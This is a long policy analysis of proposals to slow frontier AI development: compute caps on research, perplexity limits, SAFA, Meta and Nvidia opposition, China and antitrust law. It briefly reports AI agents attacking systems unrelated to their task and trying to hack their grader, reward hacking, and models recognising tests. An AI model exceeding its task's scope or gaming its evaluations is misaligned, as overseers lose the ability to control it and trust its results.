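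| Years after the cap starts | Chips in the fleet | Permitted for capabilities research | At 64 percent, without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 | 2,000,000 | 300,000 | 1,280,000 |
| 2 | 4,000,000 | 600,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 3 | 8,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 5,120,000 |

The permitted number returns to 640,000 when 150,000 × 2ᵗ = 640,000, so *t* ≈ 2.1 years. The cap still matters after that, because the company always has less than a quarter of the research chips it would have had without the cap. But the cap only delays the company from reaching a given amount of research compute by about two years.

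Better algorithms shorten the delay. If they also doubled what each chip could achieve every year, the company would regain its original research power in just over a year. This probably overstates the problem, because most better algorithms come from capabilities research, which the cap also slows. If algorithms improved by only 50% a year under the cap, recovery would take about 1.3 years.

A cap on the share of chips used for research rewards building more capacity, as the Ruhr's capacity quotas did. For every 100 chips a company adds, it can use 15 more for research. Ruhr owners sank shafts that stood partly idle, but an AI developer can earn money from the other 85 chips by serving customers. This income makes the cap easier to accept, but it also makes growth more attractive.

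A fixed number of chips would avoid this. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company may use for research and development. If the company in the example had to stay at 150,000 chips, its research share would fall to 7.5 percent after one year and below 4 percent after two. This cap is much firmer, but someone has to decide whether a company with a small fleet gets the same number of chips as one with a large fleet. A cap based on a share of each fleet looks equal, though it lets the larger company do far more research.

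### How long a delay?

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would add about a year before an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress once AI does most of the work of improving AI. They call the estimate rough and are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan, which they say they published quickly because the matter is urgent. They also think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the time to agree on something more durable.

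Any estimate like this depends on which companies accept the cap, how fast their chip fleets grow, and how much progress slows when research has less compute. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute the previous step took, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect.

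ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough check. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and the think tank IFP estimates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. Cutting research compute from 64 percent to 15 percent is slightly more than two halvings, which would set a developer back about seven months.

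Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is longer than IFP's seven months, but the two don't necessarily conflict. IFP compared all of the compute on each side, whereas the cap applies to research. Slower research could also compound, because it delays the AI models that would have sped up later research. The two estimates are at least of the same order, which gives Larsen and Dean's some support. Neither suggests that a 15 percent cap would hold AI back for long.

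### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting a test score instead of compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues for common limits based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before) and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as developing a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

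Researchers measure perplexity by showing the model a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p*, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and its GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the right tokens rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47.

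Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in ability. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though nobody knows what they will be. The main attraction of the proposal is that a developer can see the score approaching a limit, even though it can't test for abilities it hasn't thought of.

A perplexity limit also has an advantage over a compute cap when algorithms improve. A developer that finds a more efficient way to pretrain reaches the limit with fewer chips but still has to stop there. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who said in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute, so perplexity may be a better measure for pacing than compute alone.

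The limit does not cover anything after pretraining, as Pachocki acknowledges. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and can teach it to reason at length. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese outlet IT之家, gives the figures Kaplan used for OpenAI's models. The capability score combines results from many tests.

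| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

These examples mostly come from a period when pretraining had stalled. thezvi notes that OpenAI's score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2. A perplexity limit would have done very little in 2024, but it might do much more now that pretraining is advancing quickly again.

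Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, a model can learn to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Among Anthropic's recent models, those with more pretraining also did better on the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. A limit on pretraining might therefore restrict the safer part of training. But more capable models are also better at recognising tests, as Kaplan acknowledges, so some of the improvement may not be real.

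Critics at the AI Futures Project go further. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that reinforcement learning could turn existing pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human. They think these AI researchers could probably build still smarter models despite the limit.

Scores are also hard to compare across companies. OpenAI measures perplexity mainly on its own internal code, which its competitors don't have, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's method splits the same text into 20 percent fewer tokens, each token carries more information, and an equally good model gets a log-perplexity of 1.0 instead of 0.8. Microsoft has shown that a fair comparison is possible. It uses the same tokens as OpenAI and, with permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's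 data, where it scored 0.819. For other companies, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring the score per byte instead of per token.

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. They are more concerned that a company could make its score look worse without making its model less capable. Some legitimate changes to training would also affect the score, so even a competent auditor might struggle to say what counted as gaming the limit.

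Another problem Pachocki lists affects where to put the limit. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes about half of the avoidable error, and going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of what is left. The second step is about half as large but may matter just as much. Equal steps in the score would then permit larger and larger steps in ability.

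Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues would welcome a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme. Kaplan prefers to combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors based at the companies. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) identifies two things to watch in 2027: how much of the work on new models AI does itself and whether monitoring is improving.

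### What builds up while a limit holds

Each of these limits lets something accumulate that a developer could use quickly once the limit ended. If the company with a million chips dropped its 15 percent cap after one year, its research chips could jump from 300,000 to 1,280,000 almost at once. Larsen and colleagues call this a compute overhang. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time the limit gained, and that this faster progress may never happen if developers lift the limit gradually.

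A limit on training runs or perplexity lets unused ideas build up. Anthropic, for example, has postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Such a delay doesn't by itself stop researchers from finding better algorithms while they wait, and the next run can use all of them. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, but this has a similar weakness because the newer models already exist.

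Unused ideas may be the more dangerous kind of overhang. Lifland points out that competitors, including Chinese ones, could steal or otherwise learn of better algorithms before the companies that discovered them were allowed to use them. Chips that are busy serving customers are much harder to steal. This favours a cap on research compute over a limit on training runs alone, provided that auditors can tell research from other uses of compute.

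## Who would run a compute cap, and who resists one?

In early December 2026, no industry body or US government agency had the power to set a compute cap or divide it among developers. The leading AI companies had spent five months discussing how to slow down together, but their joint promises covered audits and internal controls and did not limit anyone's compute.

### From the July statement to the December meeting

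On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison puts the number at 1,324 and names Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki among them. The signers wrote that competitive pressure discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. They wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for an immediate slowdown, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

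OpenAI had helped word the statement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with American government support.

Amodei went further in his September essay. He wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

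The essay set out three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei suggested that the second step could work by limiting the compute that developers use for capabilities research or by blocking models that became too capable without matching safeguards.

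Other leaders responded within hours. Elon Musk, head of the developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work, and Altman also supported the essay, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Neither Musk's post nor Hassabis's committed a company to a limit. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models that month.

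On 29 September President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his new name for AI, with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The executives' companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Several other technology executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

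By mid-November the word "pacing" still had no agreed meaning. Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that this confused the politics, because opponents could attack plans nobody had made and supporters could promise benefits no actual mechanism would deliver.

On 30 November, Amodei gave more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model could help build its successors.

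Amodei now preferred capability thresholds to a compute cap as a way to pace AI development. A government agency would block the training or use of any model that crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. The reasoning, according to Parekh, is that a threshold rewards developers for making their models safer, whereas a compute cap only slows them down. But the agency would have to measure models' abilities directly, which is harder than counting chips. The essay gave no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

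A few hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise these limits as their safeguards improved. Parekh found no enforcer in the plan and no role for government.

On 3 December Trump's AI task force met the six companies in the accord. According to CNA, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the end of January. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention a limit on compute.

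| Measure | Proposed | Promised | Done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | A law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier developer | An external auditor at each of the six companies by 31 December | Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Waiting period before a new model helps build its successors | 60 to 90 days, by law | No joint promise | 14 days at Anthropic |
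| Slower training | Thresholds above which an agency could block training | Altman's statement to the UN | OpenAI's pause in September; Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks |
| Shared standards | A standards body with government support, later one without it | Regular meetings of the accord's signers | A first set of dates |
| Compute cap | Limits on compute for capabilities research | Nothing | Nothing |

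Anthropic calls its own measures experiments, so it could drop them. They may also put it at a disadvantage. Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

Even the promise of outside evaluators has proved hard to keep. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in, but says that neither shows them everything an employee can see, because both have trade secrets. METR, one of Anthropic's evaluators, reported that the company's rate of progress had nearly doubled in a year, mainly because it used its own AI. Anthropic kept much of the evidence confidential for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI.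 An auditor of a compute cap would need logs of every research job, which are at least as sensitive.

### SAFA and its model, FINRA

The body most likely to run an industry cap is one that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that they had begun discussing it before Amodei's first essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on it with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

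Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies wanted to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As of early December the companies had apparently not announced a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan.

李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of The Information's reporting for Chinese investors, gives the fullest account of SAFA's tasks. SAFA would support independent tests of models before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and turn developers' existing safety promises into specific requirements. None of these tasks involves setting a total for compute or dividing it among companies.

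In September, the working group had yet to settle many questions, including who could join and whether SAFA would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some of the group doubted that it had enough resources. SAFA would decide which models counted as frontier models. The group did not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

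Three of the companies involved had helped found a similar body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up in 2023 to work on safety and share good practice. SAFA's planners want it to have more power than the Forum to test and evaluate. A person who had been involved in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation without solving the problem.

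The companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Its authority depends on two things that SAFA would lack.

One is compulsory membership. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that resigned in protest would usually have to close. A developer that left SAFA could keep training models. It might lose some customers or face bad publicity, as a firm might have in 1934 if it lost its Blue Eagle. But the threat of losing the Blue Eagle worked only while firms believed in it.

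FINRA is also supervised by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals from members that FINRA has punished. This supervision protects the public if FINRA is too lenient and brokers if their rivals try to use FINRA against them. It also meets part of the objection in the Schechter case, where the Supreme Court said that Congress could not simply hand its lawmaking power to trade associations.

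SAFA's founders originally wanted federal oversight too. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the oversight plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has yet explained what SAFA could do to a developer that broke its rules.

FINRA regulates how brokers behave but does not ration how much they trade, so even a perfect copy of it would not be a quota committee. To run a compute cap, SAFA would need access to every member's compute records and a formula for dividing the total, and such formulas cause disputes. If each of the three founders had one vote, any two could outvote the third.

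SAFA would also have to deal with outsiders. Suppose its three founders adopted a strict cap, and a developer three months behind them refused to join. If that developer kept to its schedule, it would reach the founders' current level in three months, however long the cap lasted. A cap can therefore delay the most capable models by no more than the founders' lead over the strongest outsider, unless that outsider also slows down.

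### Meta, Nvidia and open models

Meta could be such an outsider. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. The White House accord is closer to his position than to Amodei's. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg could sign it without accepting any limit that a competitor had helped to set. But he called the accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, so his opposition may have softened.

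Huang also signed the accord after opposing new regulation. According to 李, the White House had considered a joint public-private regulator until Huang and Zuckerberg publicly objected. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

Nvidia has a fairly clear commercial reason to resist a compute cap. Parekh notes that a cap would directly reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds would not. But the effect depends on the cap's design. A cap on the share of chips used for research, such as Larsen and Dean's, would reward a company for buying more chips. A fixed ceiling on research chips would probably hurt Nvidia more, because a developer that reached it could buy more chips only for other uses.

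Nvidia has also invested billions of dollars in start-ups that buy its chips, so it would lose on those investments too if demand fell. Huang has unusual influence in Washington. He resigned as chief executive in November and returned less than two weeks later, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026) describes Trump as instrumental in his comeback. A compute cap therefore also has to withstand opposition from a large supplier, whereas the coal and sugar cartels had to worry about large buyers.

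Developers of open models have a different complaint. They publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or change the models. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, with standards that open developers had no part in writing. Some possible standards would also be much harder for open developers to meet. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model after an incident, but a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Because this inability to recall weights is also the main safety argument for covering open models, better representation on a committee would not settle the dispute.

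### Trump and the limits of self-regulation

Trump said at the signing that "whoever wins super intelligence wins," and he did not expect a second place. Anyone who believes this will see even a short delay as dangerous. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or how it would work.

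Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill. Trump would have to sign it, unless Congress had enough votes to override a veto. States can act without him, but a state law could not easily coordinate developers across the country.

The president wants the companies to regulate themselves, but Amodei, who leads one of them, wrote in the November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everybody. The history of cartels gives him some support, since a voluntary limit does least to restrain the producer that is least willing to hold back, and in AI that producer may also be the most dangerous.

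People outside these companies have also criticised self-regulation. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, according to Stan. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. People who want a ban may oppose a compute cap if they think it would make continued development look safe, or they may accept it as a first step.

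### Are the leading companies protecting themselves?

Critics often suspect that the leading developers want rules that keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that large companies can afford many lawyers, and would write the rules and then shut others out. Le Pogam also complains, according to Freedom Bunker, that Amodei worries about the motives of AI but not about those of the officials who would control it.

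Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, argues that auditors are likely to have close ties to the companies they audit, because few people outside the frontier developers know enough to check their work. According to 李, SAFA's list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both have obvious expertise, but critics could question their independence. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

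Anthropic's lobbying has drawn further criticism. Diario TI reports that an Anthropic draft bill, which became public in October, would have overridden state AI laws. In November Amodei wrote that federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to demand more. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight, whatever Amodei writes in his essays.

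The motive for a cap is hard to judge from its rules alone, since a quota meant to fix prices can look like one meant for conservation. But who benefits depends partly on whom the rules cover. A cap that binds only the largest developers helps their smaller rivals, just as the fifth firm in the earlier example gained when the other four held back. To protect incumbents, a cap has to bind newcomers too, or impose costs that only large companies can afford.

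The definition of a frontier model is therefore worth contesting. A critic quoted in Hot Air says that Anthropic's sample legislation covers any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶, and the critic puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷. On those figures, the legislation would cover companies well behind the frontier.

But according to McCandlish's account of their training, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The lower threshold could therefore be a sincere attempt to keep up with better algorithms and still burden small competitors. A rule based on companies' total spending on compute might cover Anthropic's efficient models without covering a start-up that trains a single model of similar size.

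One critic accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and then presenting the delay as restraint. Amodei says that the company chose to wait to improve security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, which is another argument for giving evaluators access to training plans.

### China's objections

The Chinese government has its own reasons to distrust the plan. After Amodei's September essay, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air.

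Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety, but also to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and to limit Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. To the Chinese government, this could look like a request to accept second place permanently. The whaling companies had a similar problem with Germany and Japan, which had little reason to respect quotas that reflected other countries' past catches.

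The two governments share some of the concern. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and Amodei praises White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline requires much less trust than a compute cap, because each side would have to verify a cap inside the other's data centres.

### How far behind are Chinese developers?

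Without an agreement, Chinese developers would be outside any American cap, and they are strong competitors. Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November, and Hot Air reports that it scored only 0.6 points below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index of ability. It adds that using Chinese open models can cost as little as one-thirtieth of what American ones cost.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind the leading American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They can, for example, read published research, copy features of released products, or train on the output of American models. Amodei estimates that the present gap is no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases.

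The longer estimate is close to the 13-month lead that IFP calculated from the difference in compute alone. The actual gap is only half as long, so Chinese developers presumably gain the other half by following.

There are several weak points in this reasoning:

- Nobody outside China knows exactly how much compute its developers have, particularly if they rent chips abroad. If American developers had 8 times as much instead of 16, the predicted gap would be about 10 months, and if they had 32 times as much, about 16.
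- Comparisons of public models miss whatever American companies have not released. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models, so such comparisons may now make the gap look shorter than it is.
- Chinese developers may have closed part of the gap with better algorithms of their own. In that case they depend less on American work than the estimate suggests.
- The conversion from compute to months assumes a steady relationship between the two. It could change quickly now that AI does more of the research.

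If the estimates are roughly right, they matter for how much time a cap could gain. An ordinary outsider speeds up when members hold back, as the drillers outside Texas did, but a follower may slow down because it has less to copy.

At the midpoints of the two ranges, Chinese developers would reach any given level of ability 6.5 or 13.5 months after Americans would have reached it without a cap. If the cap delayed all American developers by a year, as Larsen and Dean expect theirs to, it would delay the world's most capable models by 6.5 to 12 months, and for much of that range Chinese developers would build them first. If it delayed Americans by only seven months, the rough estimate from IFP's figures, it would still delay the most capable models by at least 6.5 months, and the United States would probably keep its lead.

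A short American cap therefore does not depend much on Chinese cooperation, but a long one does. The case for a one-year cap also depends on how many chips each side has. If American developers had only 8 times as much compute as Chinese ones, the Chinese developers would catch up in about 10 months, even with no new American advances to follow, and would overtake them before the year ended.

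## Could AI developers lawfully agree on a compute cap?

American developers would run a serious legal risk if they privately agreed on a numerical compute cap. The government could impose the same cap without any antitrust problem. Developers can also lawfully take some steps short of a cap, such as testing each other's models.

### Two tests for a restraint of trade

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts interpret the law as banning only unreasonable restraints and use two main tests to identify them.

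Bare agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output are illegal *per se*, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court does not consider whether it did any good. For most other restraints, including those that help a legitimate joint activity work, courts apply the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits to it. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football, but still ruled against the NCAA, the college sports association that set the limit. Felstead notes that the Court made this exception to the *per se* rule because rival teams cannot offer a competition unless they agree on some rules.

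The Justice Department can prosecute offenders or sue them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can also sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. In the four-firm example, the quotas raise the price from 36 to 60, so the buyers of the remaining 40 units overpay by 960. Triple damages would be 2,880 a season, five times the 576 that the firms gained together. If the firms cared only about profit, a greater than one-in-five chance of losing in court would deter them. One firm might have to pay the whole sum, which is more than seven seasons of its profit.

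### When the motive is safety

In 1935 and 1936, the major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the Midwest to keep it from lowering prices. They argued that they were preventing ruinous competition and that federal officials had encouraged such buying under the National Industrial Recovery Act. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld their convictions, holding that price-fixing was illegal whatever its purpose. Officials' knowledge and tolerance of the plan did not make it lawful either, because the companies had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining immunity.

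The signers of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. If those meetings produced a compute cap, President Trump's approval would probably not protect the companies from a lawsuit, given the second holding.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a limit on competition on safety grounds. It forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, because it thought price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided in favour of competition, so a court could not decide that competition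 was too dangerous for one profession.

Under the engineers' case, a compute cap would be hard to defend even under the rule of reason. A court could count benefits to competition, for example if customers bought more AI services because they trusted them. But it probably could not count the protection of bystanders, who would get most of the cap's benefit.

In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the defendants had a more sympathetic cause. About a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington's criminal courts refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. They argued that better pay would give their clients a better defence. The Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*. It compared the *per se* rule to a speed limit, which applies even to drivers who speed without hurting anyone.

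The lawyers could lawfully lobby the city together, but they could not jointly refuse work until it met their pay demands. AI developers can also jointly ask Congress for a compute cap, but they would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to one among themselves while they waited.

No court has ruled on a limit meant to prevent a catastrophe. Felstead thinks a judge might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is so large and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But he doubts this would reassure a company's lawyers, who would have to expect years of litigation even if they eventually won.

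### From acting alone to a common number

A developer takes the least legal risk by slowing down alone, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful if the company decided on it independently. Rivals do not break the law merely by slowing down at about the same time, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). The chatbot subscribers who sued in September therefore need evidence of an agreement. They may point out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call on the day he published it, as Holland & Knight note, but a public endorsement does not commit a developer to slowing down.

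An offer to slow down if rivals do the same is riskier. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a call with investors to offer its only rival a truce. The FTC can act against such an invitation under a separate law, even if the rival never accepts. Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Opponents could call that an invitation, though Anthropic could answer that it was taking part in a public debate about policy.

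Shared safety tests carry the least legal risk of any kind of joint action. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own tests on the other's public models, and both remained free to decide how to respond to the results. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to such a project and find little harm to competition. The risk grows if companies share release dates or use a common test to keep a rival off the market. aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

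The risk grows if one company's test result commits other companies to pause work. Under one proposal that Felstead discusses, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor and promise to pause some of its work if any developer's model failed a test. An independent auditor and objective tests would make this easier to defend than a direct agreement among the developers. But one company's failure would still reduce another's output, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement.

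Courts would probably judge an agreement to disclose audited compute figures under the rule of reason, as they usually do with exchanges of information. Public figures are easier to defend than private ones. When the Supreme Court ruled against the Sugar Institute in 1936, it objected in part that refiners shared statistics with each other but kept them from buyers. A verified compute allocation disclosure would be open to everyone, and a developer that published one voluntarily, or because a law required it, would not need an agreement with its rivals.

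Still, every developer would learn from a fortnightly report how hard its rivals were pushing their research. If the developers already had an understanding about pace, the reports would help them enforce it, and a plaintiff would use the reports as evidence. Older or less detailed figures would reduce this risk, but they would also make a cap harder to verify.

An agreed numerical cap carries the most legal risk of the four. Companies compete by improving their products, and a cap would eventually leave customers with weaker models than they would otherwise have had. The Justice Department has treated joint limits on research as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 it accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. Developers could argue that a cap limits an input, not what they sell. Larsen and Dean's version would even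 free chips to serve customers, so prices might fall at first.

Felstead also points out that firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defectors would make a pause work, but are also what a plaintiff needs to prove an agreement and its terms. The same is true of a compute cap, so making it vague enough to reduce the legal risk substantially would also make it useless.

### What the agencies can offer

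Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says that it does not intend to sue over a proposal, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A body planning a cap would have to submit its plan before starting, presumably with its formula, membership and rules for handling members' data. A favourable letter would state only the department's present intention, and customers and states could still sue. Felstead suggests that developers may have not requested a letter because a refusal to answer would add to the uncertainty and might lead to an investigation.

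The agencies could also issue general guidance. Their guidelines from 2000 had "safety zones" for collaborations whose members held no more than 20 percent of a market, and for research ventures that faced at least three independent rivals. The agencies withdrew these guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones on 23 February 2026. By July, according to aicentral, they had not issued a replacement. Safety zones like the old ones would do little for a compute cap, because a cap has to cover most of the leading developers to achieve much.

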